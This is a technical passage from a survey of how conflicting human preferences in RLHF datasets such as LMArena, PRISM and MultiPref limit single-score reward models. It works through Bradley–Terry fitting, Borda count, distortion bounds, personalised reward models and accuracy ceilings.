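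However, answers that expressed uncertainty or deflected the question also lost 14 points in HH-RLHF, so its annotators did not like evasive answers in general. They seem to have wanted a direct answer to an ordinary request and a refusal of a harmful one. Annotators can therefore prefer much the same behaviour for one prompt and reject it for another within a single dataset.

PRISM has another pattern that could look like a contradiction. Answers that asserted definite opinions lost 8 points with its annotators, while answers that declined to give any opinion on a controversial topic lost 14, so the annotators apparently wanted something in between. Length can work the same way. Someone who wants about 150 words will choose a 150-word answer over a 30-word one, and also over a 600-word one. That preference is consistent, but no single weight for length can describe it.

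Some negative weights come from the choice of prompts. In Community Alignment, answers that emphasised environmental sustainability had a win rate 34 points lower. Movva and colleagues read examples and concluded that sustainability was usually irrelevant to what the person had asked. Hostility to environmentalism is an unlikely explanation, since most annotators placed themselves in the political centre or on the left. A reward model trained on these votes might still penalise any mention of sustainability, even when people ask about it.

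Developers often combine several datasets for training, so opposite labels may partly cancel out or affect the model in unintended ways. Labels that favor or penalize refusals can have a large effect. Movva and colleagues trained a reward model on LMArena votes and tested it on the safety questions of RewardBench 2, a benchmark for reward models. It got 8.9% right, far below the 25% expected from guessing. After they swapped the winner and loser in the 1,000 comparisons where the refusal feature was strongest and retrained the model, its safety score rose to 46.2%, with no clear loss on other subjects. The first model had evidently learned the voters' dislike of refusals and applied it to requests that an assistant should refuse.

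### Opposite criteria within one dataset

Average effects can also hide people who want the opposite. In Community Alignment, responses that used paragraphs instead of bullet points had a win rate 48 points lower, even after adjusting for length. A developer who saw only this average might reasonably conclude that everyone likes lists, and overlook any who prefer paragraphs.

The dataset records which annotator made each choice, so Movva and colleagues could estimate how much the weight varied between people, assuming that the weights followed a bell curve. For paragraphs instead of lists, the average weight was −0.37 and the standard deviation was 0.42, almost twice as large as for any other attribute. On this estimate, about 18% of annotators had a positive weight and so preferred paragraphs. This figure depends on the assumed bell curve and is not a count of individuals, but it is better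 evidence that people have opposite criteria than anything in the LMArena analysis, which did not group votes by voter.

The preference for paragraphs also varied with age, education and gender. Preferences for other attributes varied with country or politics. For example, political groups differed in how much they liked answers that offered cultural or spiritual reflections instead of practical details. These differences were statistically reliable.

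### A cross-check with a fixed list of traits

The conflicts between datasets might depend on the particular features that the autoencoder found. *Feedback Forensics* (Findeis, Kaufmann and colleagues, 2025) used a simpler method, with a list of 40 traits drawn up in advance. For each pair of answers, a Gemini model picked the one that showed more of a trait, or said that the trait didn't apply. The researchers then measured how well these picks matched the human votes, using a version of kappa that is 1 if the answer with more of the trait always wins, −1 if it always loses, and 0 if it wins half the time.

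The table gives some results for three datasets. The percentages in brackets show the share of pairs in which the Gemini model found a difference in the trait.

| Trait | MultiPref | LMArena | PRISM |
|---|---|---|---|
| More verbose | +0.35 (96%) | +0.16 (96%) | +0.27 (94%) |
| More structured formatting | +0.50 (47%) | +0.24 (71%) | +0.46 (20%) |
| More factually correct | +0.51 (14%) | +0.35 (30%) | +0.51 (26%) |
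| More casual language | +0.20 (7%) | +0.20 (12%) | −0.30 (17%) |
| More humour | +0.46 (2%) | +0.38 (5%) | −0.16 (1%) |
| Refuses to answer | +0.18 (5%) | −0.75 (7%) | −0.33 (16%) |
| More offensive | −0.70 (1%) | +0.74 (1%) | −0.43 (2%) |

The pattern largely supports Movva and colleagues. LMArena voters strongly disliked refusals, while MultiPref annotators slightly favoured them. PRISM participants disliked casual language and humour. The more offensive answer won about 87% of the time on LMArena (kappa +0.74) but about 15% of the time in MultiPref (kappa −0.70). HH-RLHF was not one of the three datasets, but MultiPref takes some of its prompts from the same Anthropic collection, which may help explain why its annotators were more tolerant of refusals.

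Most of these reversals affect few comparisons. The LMArena result for offensive answers comes from only 70 pairs out of 10,000. The traits that differ most often, such as length and formatting, had effects in the same direction in all three datasets and varied only in strength. Voters on LMArena also had shared tendencies, which qualifies the conclusion of Jia and colleagues. Longer, better-structured and more accurate answers won more often than they lost, and Movva and colleagues found that headings, lists and bold type raised the win rate there by 19 points.

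The results depend partly on which model judges the traits. Findeis and colleagues compared Gemini's judgments with those of two of the researchers on 101 pairs and ten traits. When Gemini and the researchers both judged that a trait applied, they picked the same answer 88% of the time on average. They agreed less often about whether a trait applied. In a separate analysis of chatbots' styles, the researchers replaced Gemini with a Claude model, and one chatbot's score for casual language changed by 0.60 on a scale from −1 to 1. The reversal for casual language is therefore less certain than the much larger one for refusals.

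### Ratings against direct choices

Knowing the topic, the setting or the person could resolve many of these contradictions, but it would help less if people's preferences changed with how researchers asked about them. *Peering Through Preferences* (Bansal, Dang and Grover, 2023) studied this using answers from Alpaca-7B, a small language model. Annotators either rated a single answer from 1 to 7 or compared two answers, choosing the better one or calling them equal. Both sets of instructions mentioned accuracy, coherence and harmlessness, and left room for personal judgment.

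To compare the methods, the researchers turned each pair of ratings into a choice, with the higher-rated answer winning and equal ratings counting as a tie. The two methods gave the same result in only 40.6% of 500 comparisons judged by people, and in 42% of 42,000 comparisons judged by GPT-3.5-Turbo.

The two methods conflicted less than the headline figure suggests. They gave opposite winners in only 14.2% of the human comparisons. In another 45.0%, one method gave a tie and the other gave a winner. Ties are common with ratings because a seven-point scale can't capture small differences, and the annotators gave many answers the top mark. When both methods gave a winner, they agreed about two-thirds of the time. Agreement across all the results was still poor, with a Cohen's kappa of only about 0.11.

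It is also unclear how much of the mismatch came from the method. Bansal and colleagues collected the ratings and the choices independently, so a mismatch may reflect two people's different opinions. They also measured ordinary disagreement by comparing one annotator's direct choices with the majority of three others. Agreement was 62.7%, with half a point given when only one side called a tie. Under the same rule, the ratings and the direct choices agreed about 63% of the time. The two calculations are not exactly equivalent, but switching methods seems to have caused little more disagreement than switching annotators.

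One example from Bansal and colleagues suggests that the method can change which attributes people notice. Annotators who compared two answers directly preferred the one that was dense with information and found the other dull. In separate ratings, the dense answer lost marks for its density and for not following the instructions, while the duller one got an average score. Dullness may be easy to notice when answers are side by side, whereas an annotator who sees only one answer can compare it only with the instructions. Bansal and colleagues also found that pairs with conflicting results tended to be closer in quality, so a small change in emphasis could reverse the choice.

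The way people judged the answers affected which reward model appeared better. The researchers trained one reward model on ratings and another on direct choices, both supplied by GPT-3.5-Turbo. They used each to pick the best of 64 Alpaca answers, and people judged the picks against answers from an older OpenAI model, DaVinci-003. When people chose directly between answers, Alpaca won 33.9% of the time without a reward model, 39.2% with the one trained on ratings, and 45.1% with the one trained on choices. When people rated the answers separately, the model trained on choices lost its advantage: it gained 4.3 points over using no reward model, while the one trained on ratings gained 5.0.

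To isolate the effect of the method, an experiment would need to have each person judge the same answers using both methods, and repeat one of them after a break. The repeat would provide a baseline for how often people change their choice even when the question stays the same, which the three-day retest in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* showed they sometimes do.

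## What a single score cannot represent

Suppose that researchers could remove every careless vote from a preference dataset, so that each remaining choice showed what the person really wanted. A general reward model trained on those choices would still misjudge some people. The argument for this has three premises:

1. Some people rank the same answers to the same prompt in opposite orders.
2. A general reward model receives no information about who is asking.
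3. Its scores put the answers to a prompt in a single order.

If Ana prefers answer A to answer B and Ben prefers B to A, scoring A higher is wrong for Ben, scoring B higher is wrong for Ana, and a tie is wrong for both. More data cannot make a single set of scores right for both people.

### Testing the premises

The strong opposite preferences in MultiPref and HelpSteer2 are good evidence that people rank answers in opposite orders. A few real cases are enough to support the argument, but how much the problem matters in practice depends on how many there are.

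A prompt can reveal a lot about the person who wrote it, so the claim that the model has no information about that person is less secure. Someone who asks for a five-minute bedtime story with no monsters has already specified much of what would make one story better than another. The argument applies only to what the prompt leaves out. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use the term *hidden context* for anything that affects people's choices but is not part of the model's input. Examples are the annotator's identity and the instructions the annotator followed. In HH-RLHF, some comparisons record which answer was more helpful and others record which was more harmless. When a reward model is trained on both sets together, its input does not include which standard applied.

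Scores always put answers in a single order, but some models compare answers without scoring them. An LLM judge that reads two answers side by side could prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, which no set of scores allows. It would still give Ana and Ben, who disagree about A and B, the same verdict, so it would be wrong for one of them. A distributional reward model, which predicts how widely opinions of an answer vary, could show that people are divided, but not which answer Ana prefers. The argument therefore rests mostly on the missing information about the person.

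### A 60% vote with two explanations

Suppose 100 people each vote once between a direct answer and one full of caveats, and 60 choose the direct one. Each person might pick the direct answer 60% of the time, or 60 people might always want directness while 40 always want caveats. The Bradley–Terry model fits the same score gap of about 0.41 in both cases, since sigmoid(0.41) is about 60%.

The two populations need different treatment. Giving everyone the direct answer does little harm if they all waver, but if there are two camps, 40 people get an answer they would reject every time. Without knowing who is choosing, nobody can predict more than 60% of the votes in either population, a limit called the *accuracy ceiling*. Knowing which camp each person belongs to would raise the ceiling to 100%, but knowing who a waverer is would not raise it.

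Asking the same 100 people to vote again would distinguish the two cases, while even a million votes from new people would not. Waverers would repeat their choice 52% of the time (0.6² + 0.4²), and members of the two camps would always repeat theirs. Most preference datasets lack such repeat votes.

The position paper *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (Gârbacea, 2026) goes further and argues that a pooled model cannot distinguish agreement from an even split, but it can when a pair has enough votes. A unanimous vote then produces a large gap between the scores, and an even split produces none. The model still cannot distinguish an even split between two committed camps from a population that doesn't care.

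### Two groups and three answers

With three answers, pooling can also produce vote shares that no set of Bradley–Terry scores can match. Suppose 60% of people score answers A, B and C 3, 0 and −3, while the other 40% score them −3, 0 and 3. Each person follows the Bradley–Terry formula exactly. A beats B with probability sigmoid(3), or 95.3%, in the larger group and 4.7% in the smaller one. Overall, A wins 0.6 × 95.3% + 0.4 × 4.7% = 59% of the votes against B, and B wins the same share against C.

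A single Bradley–Terry model that matched those two results would need a score gap of 0.366 between A and B and another 0.366 between B and C. The gap between A and C would then be 0.732, which implies that A beats C 67.5% of the time. The true figure is 60%, because each group votes almost unanimously on A and C, so the overall result stays close to the 60–40 split between the groups.

If training includes all three pairs equally often, the fit settles on a compromise that is wrong everywhere:

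| Comparison | Larger group | Smaller group | Everyone | Best single set of scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A beats B | 95.3% | 4.7% | 59.1% | 56.4% |
| B beats C | 95.3% | 4.7% | 59.1% | 56.4% |
| A beats C | 99.8% | 0.2% | 60.0% | 62.6% |

In *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025) prove more generally that one Bradley–Terry model cannot represent a mixture of different ones. The errors in the last column are only about three percentage points, so a developer looking at overall accuracy might never notice them. The order A, B, C is right for the larger group but backwards for the smaller one, so a system that always serves the top-scoring answer would give 40% of people the one they like least.

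A population of identical Bradley–Terry voters could not produce 59%, 59% and 60%. Someone who trusted the formula to describe individuals could therefore infer that these people were not all alike, but could not tell from the votes who belonged to which group.

### Three groups and a voting cycle

Sometimes no order at all agrees with the majority. Take three versions of the scene with the lamia, one frightening, one funny and one sad, and three equally large groups of readers:

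| Group | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Frightening | Funny | Sad |
| 2 | Funny | Sad | Frightening |
| 3 | Sad | Frightening | Funny |

Groups 1 and 3 prefer the frightening scene to the funny one, groups 1 and 2 prefer the funny scene to the sad one, and groups 2 and 3 prefer the sad scene to the frightening one. Each comparison ends two to one. To match these results, the frightening scene would have to score higher than the funny one, the funny one higher than the sad one, and the sad one higher than the frightening one, which is impossible with any three numbers. The Marquis de Condorcet described such cycles in voting in the eighteenth century. They can occur even when every reader has a clear and consistent ranking, as here.

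The Bradley–Terry model gives all three scenes the same score because each wins half of its comparisons, so it predicts an even split in every comparison, when the true split is 67% to 33%. A strict order would match the majority in only two of the three comparisons and correctly predict 56% of individual votes. A judge that compared scenes directly could match the majority in all three and correctly predict 67%. A model given each reader's group would predict 100%. In this example, using a single order lowers accuracy by 11 percentage points, and not having the reader's group lowers it by another 33.

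### What pooled training converges to

Pooled training still produces scores, even when they fit badly. Siththaranjan and colleagues showed that these scores rank answers by their *Borda count*, the average probability that an answer beats another one. Their result assumes unlimited data, pairs drawn uniformly at random, and a model free to give any answer any score, with a small penalty to keep the scores finite. Borda count is named after an eighteenth-century voting rule that gives candidates points according to their place in each voter's ranking.

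Votes push an answer's score up or down, and these effects balance when the model predicts as many wins for each answer as it actually had. An answer with a higher score has a higher predicted chance of beating each rival, so it must also have won more often overall.

Under this rule, the majority's favorite can lose. Suppose that 60% of readers rank the funny scene first, the frightening one second and the sad one last, while 40% rank them frightening, sad, funny. The funny scene beats each of the others 60% of the time, so its Borda count is 60%. The frightening scene beats the funny one 40% of the time and the sad one 100% of the time, so its Borda count is the average, 70%. Pooled training would therefore rank the frightening scene first, although most readers like the funny one best. Without the sad scene in the data, the funny one would rank first.

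Voters could exploit this. If the 60% falsely claimed to prefer the sad scene to the frightening one, the frightening scene's Borda count would drop to 40% and their favourite would win. *RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation* (Park, Liu and colleagues, 2024) proposes charging annotators in a way that makes honest reporting their best strategy. Ordinary annotators may have little reason to misreport their preferences, since few of them will notice their effect on a model.

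A third answer can change how two others rank even when nobody is trying to manipulate the result. Shirali and colleagues give an example with two equally common types of user and three answers, the rarest of which makes up 2% of the data. Raising its share to 4% reverses the order of the other two, even with unlimited votes and no change in anyone's preferences. To see whether this could happen with realistic opinions, they estimated how political groups would score the options in 1,519 questions from Pew Research Center surveys. Changing how often each option appeared could alter the Borda ranking in 306 of the questions (20%) and the top option in 136. They based the scores on the shares of people who picked each survey option, so the test shows how sensitive the rule is to plausible divisions of opinion, but it did not use votes on chatbot answers.

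Borda count can also favour an answer that nobody likes much. In another of their examples, a third of users love long summaries, a third love short ones, and a third slightly prefer medium length:

| Summary | Likes long | Likes short | Slightly prefers medium | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 0 | 4 | 0 | 1.33 |
| Medium | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| Long | 4 | 0 | 0 | 1.33 |

The medium summary has the lowest average score, yet it beats each of the others in 50.3% of votes. That margin is tiny, but a language model trained hard enough to maximise the learned score would write medium summaries for everyone.

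### Votes and strength of preference

When people vote between two answers, a vote for a slightly better answer counts as much as a vote for a much better one. Siththaranjan and colleagues illustrate the danger with a chatbot that advises students on applying to college. Most of its users come from well-off families and would rather not read about Pell Grants, which help low-income students in the United States pay for college. Suppose the information is worth −1 to 80% of users and 20 to the others. Its average value is 0.8 × (−1) + 0.2 × 20 = 3.2, so including it would do more good than harm. But an answer that includes it loses a direct comparison by 80% to 20%, so the reward model learns to give such answers lower scores.

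Counting the votes differently would not solve this. If the information were worth only 2 to the low-income students, its average value would be −0.4 and leaving it out would be right, but the vote would still be 80 to 20. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always rank answers correctly by average value from anonymous comparisons. Their proof assumes that people always choose the answer they value more. Shirali and colleagues extend the result to people who choose less consistently when two answers are close in value, as in the Bradley–Terry model.

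Pooled training ranks answers by average value if people's departures from the average follow the same distribution for every answer and are independent from one answer to the next. These conditions are plausible when the departures come from momentary lapses of attention, but implausible for Pell Grants, where opinions vary far more about one answer than about the others.

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, calculated how bad the loss can get. They suppose that each person values answers between 0 and 1 and votes by the Bradley–Terry formula, with a constant β that controls how reliably people choose the answer they value more. *Distortion* is the best achievable average value divided by the average value that a method delivers, in the population where this ratio is worst. If each person votes once, no method can guarantee a distortion below

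(β/2) × (1 + e^−β) / (1 − e^−β),

even with unlimited voters. When β is 1, someone choosing between a perfect answer and a worthless one picks the perfect one 73% of the time, and the bound is 1.08. When β is 5, they pick it 99% of the time, and the bound is 2.53, so some population would get only about 40% of the value it could have had. Decisive voters make the guarantee worse because hesitation is informative. A person who wavers reveals that the two answers are close, whereas a near-certain vote leaves open whether the difference is moderate or enormous.

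For large β, standard reinforcement learning from human feedback has a distortion of at least about β, twice this lower bound. The distortion can grow exponentially with β when training includes the usual requirement that the language model stay close to its starting point. An alternative called Nash learning from human feedback achieves the lower bound. It uses no scores and looks for a mixture of answers that no other mixture beats on average in the votes. For the three lamia scenes, it would show each one a third of the time. These distortion figures are for the worst possible population, and real users may lose far less.

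### What a smaller group loses

A good average can hide a group that does badly. Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, derive a minimum distance between what a pooled reward model learns and what it would have learned from one group alone. If φ stands for the pooled model's parameters and φᵤ for those that fit group u, they obtain

‖φ − φᵤ‖ ≥ ε(1 − ηᵤ) / 4D.

Here ηᵤ is the group's share of the votes, D is an upper limit on the size of the numerical features that describe an answer, and ε measures how much the group's choices differ from everyone else's. A second result shows that this distance leads to a loss for the group once a language model is trained on the pooled scores. Chakraborty and colleagues call this an impossibility result because no amount of data closes the gap.

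With only two groups, the factor 1 − ηᵤ is the other group's share. The pooled vote is a weighted average, so its distance from one group is the distance between the groups multiplied by the other group's share. In the earlier example with scores of 3, 0 and −3, A beats B 95.3% of the time in one group and 4.7% in the other, a difference of 90.6 points. The pooled figure is 36 points from the larger group and 54 from the smaller one. In an experiment with simulated users, Chakraborty and colleagues found that a reward model's accuracy for one group fell from 70% when the groups were equal in size to 42% when that group was outnumbered ten to one.

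The proof assumes that the score is a weighted sum of fixed features, that the data are unlimited, and that one group differs from the rest more than any other does. It also assumes that the pooled model exactly reproduces the mixture of the groups' votes, which a single Bradley–Terry model generally cannot do. The precise bound is therefore less certain than the basic point that averaging moves the model further from a smaller group's preferences.

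### When pooling goes against everyone

In *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024) show that a reward model trained on pooled preferences can even rank two answers in an order that every voter rejects. They apply social choice theory, the mathematical study of collective decisions, and check whether reward models meet two of its standard requirements. *Pareto optimality* requires that if everyone prefers one answer to another, the model must rank that answer higher. *Pairwise majority consistency* requires that if some ranking agrees with the majority on every pair, the model must produce that ranking.

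Like Chakraborty and colleagues, they assume that a score is a weighted sum of fixed features and that each voter's own ranking comes from such a sum. Under these assumptions, the Bradley–Terry model fails both requirements, as do other methods that minimise a similar loss.

For example, suppose each answer is scored on two features, detail and warmth, with C at (0, 0), B at (1, 1) and A at (2, 1). A majority of 60% adds the two features together, so it ranks A first, then B, then C. The other 40% dislikes detail and ignores warmth, so it ranks them in the opposite order. All three comparisons split 60 to 40, so the best fit spaces the scores evenly. Detail rises by one unit from C to B and again from B to A, but warmth rises only from C to B, so even spacing requires a weight of zero on warmth.

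An answer D with features (−0.1, 0.2) is slightly less detailed than C and somewhat warmer. The majority prefers D to C because D's features add up to 0.1, and the minority prefers D because it has less detail. The fitted score counts only detail, so it ranks C above D even though every voter prefers D. Ge and colleagues prove that this can happen even when the training data include votes on all the answers involved.

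Borda count would respect a unanimous vote if the model could give every answer any score. It can fail when the scores must be computed from a limited set of features and the voters otherwise disagree. Real reward models are less restricted because their features usually change during training too, but more flexibility does not necessarily help. Hollender and Kraiczy (2026), in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, prove that unanimous preferences can still lose when the score is a polynomial of any fixed degree or comes from a network with one hidden layer of fixed width. Nobody has shown how often this happens in large language models.

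The choice of training pairs also matters here. Hollender and Kraiczy restore Pareto optimality for weighted sums in an idealised setting where the differences between paired answers point equally often in every direction and all have the same length. Ge and colleagues instead change the voting rule to one that ranks answers by how many rivals each one beats, as far as the features allow, and never contradicts a unanimous vote. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (2026) presents a more practical algorithm. It produces fewer violations of both requirements than the Bradley–Terry model and can handle voting cycles, but like the other approaches, it still gives Ana and Ben the same ranking.

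### When one answer must serve everyone

A defender of pooled scores could reply that some compromise is unavoidable, because a public notice has one text and a chatbot with no information about its user still has to answer. Shirali and colleagues add that a single policy may be better even when personalisation is possible, for example if a shared standard of truth or safety matters more than individual taste.

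This is correct, but it doesn't settle which compromise to make. In the example with groups of 60% and 40%, answer A has the highest average score, at 0.6 × 3 + 0.4 × (−3) = 0.6. Chakraborty and colleagues instead sort users into groups by their votes, train a reward model for each group, and then train the language model to raise the score of the worst-off group. Their method would favour B, which gives both groups 0, over A, which gives the smaller group −3.

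Protecting the worst-off group is a problem because we can infer only differences between scores from votes. Adding 10 to all of the larger group's scores would raise them to 13, 10 and 7 for A, B and C without changing the predicted votes. The smaller group would then have the lower score for every answer, so the method would switch to C, that group's favourite. The same shift would raise the average score of each answer by 6 points, leaving their order by average unchanged. Shirali and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, only a weighted average of people's scores gives an order that does not depend on such arbitrary shifts.

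Averaging Bradley–Terry scores is not neutral either. The formula treats consistent choices as a sign of strong preference, so someone who always votes the same way will seem to care more than someone whose votes vary. Gârbacea cites Arrow's theorem that no rule for combining rankings can meet all of a short list of reasonable conditions. She acknowledges that the theorem does not apply directly to reward models, but uses it to support the broader claim that every way of combining preferences involves a value judgement.

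Training on pooled votes settles that judgement by default in favour of Borda count, whose results depend partly on which answers happened to be in the data. A developer who wants the average score instead needs some information about who cast which votes. Shirali and colleagues show that pairs of votes from the same person are enough for an approximate correction, because they reveal how much people differ. With more data, a developer can estimate each person's scores separately and then combine them, as Park and colleagues do in one of their approaches.

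### One network with the missing input

If a reward model's input includes information that distinguishes people with opposite preferences, a single network can represent them all, so each user doesn't need a separate model. The network computes r(answer, z) rather than r(answer), where z describes the user or states the criterion to apply. In the example with two groups, it would return 3, 0 and −3 for one value of z and −3, 0 and 3 for the other. With the lamia scenes, the cycle disappears because each group of readers ranks the scenes consistently.

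Poddar, Wan and colleagues (2024), in *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning*, built a model of this kind. One part takes a few of a person's earlier choices and summarises them as z, and another uses z to score new answers. In their example, some users prefer detailed answers and others prefer concise ones. An ordinary Bradley–Terry model scores the two answers equally, whereas theirs can score the detailed answer higher for some users and the concise one higher for others. Training it requires several choices from the same person, but no personal details such as age or nationality.

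Knowing a user's type can help more than finding a better compromise between types. In *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026) describe two equally common types of user who prefer opposite answers, valuing their preferred answer at 1 and the other at 0. Any fixed answer or mixture of the two has an average value of 0.5, while a system that knows the user's type can reach 1. They also tested a method that learns from one comparison per person but knows each person's groups. Using people's ratings of four coffees, they divided the best value that one fixed policy could give each group by the value the group actually received. For the group that did worst, this ratio averaged 1.08 with their method and 1.28 with Nash learning, which ignores groups.

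Brodkey and colleagues prove that if the extra input is unrelated to what people want, no method can improve on the worst-case guarantee for a single policy. Nationality, for example, would have helped little with the everyday requests behind Community Alignment.

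## How existing reward models and judges handle subjective answers

Actual reward models may do worse than the best possible single score, for reasons unrelated to how people disagree. Jia and colleagues tested seven published reward models on their held-out subjective comparisons from LMArena and compared the results with the models' scores on RewardBench 2, which mostly rewards correctness.

| Reward model | RewardBench 2 | Subjective pairs |
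|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | 84.1% | 68.7% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B | 78.4% | 66.9% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.2-3B | 74.7% | 66.9% |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B-v0.2 | 71.8% | 62.1% |
| Llama-3.1-Tulu-3-8B-SFT-RM-RB2 | 68.2% | 60.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Base-RM-RB2 | 64.9% | 61.0% |
| Llama-3.1-Tulu-3-8B-RM | 59.0% | 62.3% |

The scores in the two columns are not comparable, because guessing gets about 25% right on RewardBench 2 and 50% on the subjective pairs. The spread within each column is more informative, with the best and worst models 25 points apart on RewardBench 2 and fewer than nine points apart on the subjective pairs. The two columns still have a correlation of 0.82, so whatever makes a reward model better at recognising correct answers also seems to help a little with subjective ones.

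Jia and colleagues also trained a small language model, Qwen3-4B, on the LMArena votes. Its accuracy rose from 59.5% to 64.6% on unfamiliar topics but fell from 65.1% to 62.3% on unfamiliar kinds of criteria. They conclude that the votes contain no simple shared bias that a model could learn. But the best Skywork model scored 67.9% and 69.4% on the same two tests with no more information about the voters, so the votes must have had more in common than Qwen3-4B learned from them.

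### Larger models and more data

In machine learning, developers usually respond to a low score by first trying a bigger model and more data. Wang and colleagues did this with WorldPM. They trained reward models with 1.5 billion to 72 billion parameters on 15 million pairs of answers from the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange, treating the answer with more net upvotes in each pair as the better one. They then measured the loss on three kinds of test.

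On adversarial tests, where the rejected answer contained a planted error or was fluent but off the point, the loss fell steadily with more training data at every model size. On objective tests, which had checkable answers in subjects such as mathematics and programming, the smallest model didn't improve on any test, the 7-billion-parameter model improved on some and got worse on others, and the largest improved on all of them. The subjective tests used LMArena votes, HelpSteer2 ratings and GPT-4's choices. More training data didn't help on any of these tests at any model size, and sometimes the loss rose. The 7-billion and 72-billion-parameter models performed about equally well on them.

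Wang and colleagues suspect that style is partly to blame. Early in training, their model got 82% of pairs right when the longer answer had won but only 57% when the shorter one had. With more training, it improved on the second group without losing accuracy on the first, so it came to rely less on length. If LMArena voters and GPT-4 still favour long, heavily formatted answers, a reward model that no longer does will score lower when tested against their choices.

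To test the idea, they predicted each choice from two things at once:

P(A wins) = sigmoid(αD + βZ),

where D is the gap between the model's scores and Z stands for the differences in length, lists, headings and bold type. The βZ term accounts for the voters' taste in style, so a reward model no longer loses marks for ignoring it. With this adjustment, the largest model did beat the 7-billion-parameter one, except on GPT-4's choices, where it was slightly behind. Extra training data still made no difference. Style therefore explains why size seemed not to matter, but not why more data was no help, which Wang and colleagues leave as an open question.

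The source of the data may matter here, because Stack Exchange users mostly vote on technical answers written by people, and more of their votes may add little information about what a chatbot user wants from a poem. Wang and colleagues got better results when they trained the same models further on about 800,000 ordinary preference pairs. Model size helped only a little with subjective answers. After the style adjustment, accuracy on LMArena votes was 66.8% for the 7-billion-parameter model and 68.9% for the 72-billion-parameter one, while the larger model led by about three to nine points on five sets of checkable questions.

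*On Diversified Preferences of Large Language Model Alignment* (Zeng, Dai and colleagues, 2024) appears to reach the opposite conclusion. Among reward models trained on feedback from people with different tastes, larger models handled these differences better than smaller ones. But the models ranged only from 1.3 billion to 7 billion parameters. In the WorldPM experiments, the 1.5-billion-parameter model's results on subjective tests also differed from those of the other two models, and increasing size stopped helping only above 7 billion. The two studies may have observed different parts of the same relationship between model size and performance.

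Zeng and colleagues also recommend judging reward models by their *calibration error*, the gap between predicted probabilities and actual outcomes. If a model gives one answer in each of many pairs a 70% chance of winning, those answers should win about 70% of the time. Calibration error suits subjective requests better than accuracy does, because when people split 60 to 40 on a pair, the right prediction is 60%.

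*Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) studied reward models that write out a verdict instead of computing a score. Training with larger reward models produced better language models, even when the reward model was larger than the language model. But the study measured quality with another learned reward model, not with human judgments. The result shows that size helps in matching one fixed standard, but not whether it helps in serving people whose standards conflict.

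### How high could accuracy go?

Jia and colleagues offer a simpler explanation for the low scores. Their best model scored under 70%, and earlier work had found that human annotators agree with one another only 70% to 80% of the time. They infer that reward models have reached a limit set by human disagreement. Some such limit must exist, but it does not equal the agreement rate.

Suppose that a share p of people prefer the more popular answer in a pair, so p is at least one half. The best predictor always names the popular answer, so the accuracy ceiling on that pair is p. Two people drawn at random agree with probability

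a = p² + (1 − p)².

Solving for p gives

p = (1 + √(2a − 1)) / 2.

If two people agree 70% of the time, the majority share p is about 0.82. The best predictor always picks the majority view, so it is right on about 82% of votes. This is well above the agreement rate because people who vote by their own taste sometimes hold the minority view.

This assumes that people disagree to the same degree on every pair. Suppose instead that people are unanimous on 40% of pairs and evenly split on the other 60%. Two people then agree on 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 70% of pairs, as before. The best predictor gets all the unanimous pairs and half of the rest right, so its accuracy is also 70%.

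These two cases are the extremes. On any one pair, 1 − p is no larger than p, so

p² + (1 − p)² ≤ p² + p(1 − p) = p,

and the ceiling is never below the agreement rate. The upper limit holds because the square-root formula gives a curve that bends downwards. For a given average agreement, mixing pairs with different splits can only lower the best possible accuracy. Altogether,

a ≤ accuracy ceiling ≤ (1 + √(2a − 1)) / 2.

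| Two people agree | Lowest possible ceiling | Highest possible ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 60% | 72% |
| 70% | 70% | 82% |
| 80% | 80% | 89% |

Agreement of 70% to 80% would thus put the ceiling between 70% and 89%. The best model's 68.7% is just below that range, so it could be almost at the ceiling or 20 points away. The agreement rates also come from other datasets, and nobody knows how often LMArena voters would agree on these comparisons, because each has only one vote. Jia and colleagues summarize their finding as a roughly 70:30 split in preferences, but if every pair of answers split people 70:30, two people would agree only 0.7² + 0.3² = 58% of the time, well below the 70% to 80% cited in support.

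Model scores also give a lower bound on a test's ceiling. If any model without information about the voters gets 80% of a test right, the ceiling is about 80% or higher, so human disagreement can't fully explain another model's score of 60%.

### Tests that leave room above the models

*Open Rubric System* (Jia, Yang and colleagues at Alibaba, 2026) tested many reward models on about 1,200 LMArena comparisons in Chinese. The Skywork model that scored 68.7% on the subjective English pairs scored 79.6% here, while two earlier Skywork models scored 57.6% and 62.2%. An LLM judge working from a written set of principles reached 82.3%. So 70% is not a general limit on predicting LMArena votes, and newer reward models predict them better than older ones. However, the comparisons covered many kinds of request, including factual ones. The researchers had also marked obvious labelling errors after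 consulting several strong LLM judges, which could favour models that agree with those judges.

*Beyond Correctness* (2025), from ByteDance and the M-A-P group, gives stronger evidence about taste. It uses 1,800 pairs of creative-writing answers in English and Chinese, screened to remove answers with bad grammar, factual errors or clear departures from the prompt. Trained annotators scored each answer from 0 to 3 for creative quality. The test kept only pairs where at least two of three annotators favoured the same answer and the scores differed by at least one point. Although people largely agreed on these pairs, four conventional reward models picked the preferred answer only 52.7% of the time on average and 14 LLM judges 53.9%, barely better than chance.

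One model, RM-R1-Qwen2.5-7B, did far better. It writes out its reasoning before giving a verdict, and it got 81.8% of the English pairs and 73.3% of the Chinese pairs right. It had no information about the annotators either, so the highest accuracy possible without that information must be around 80% or higher for the English pairs. The conventional models scored well below that.

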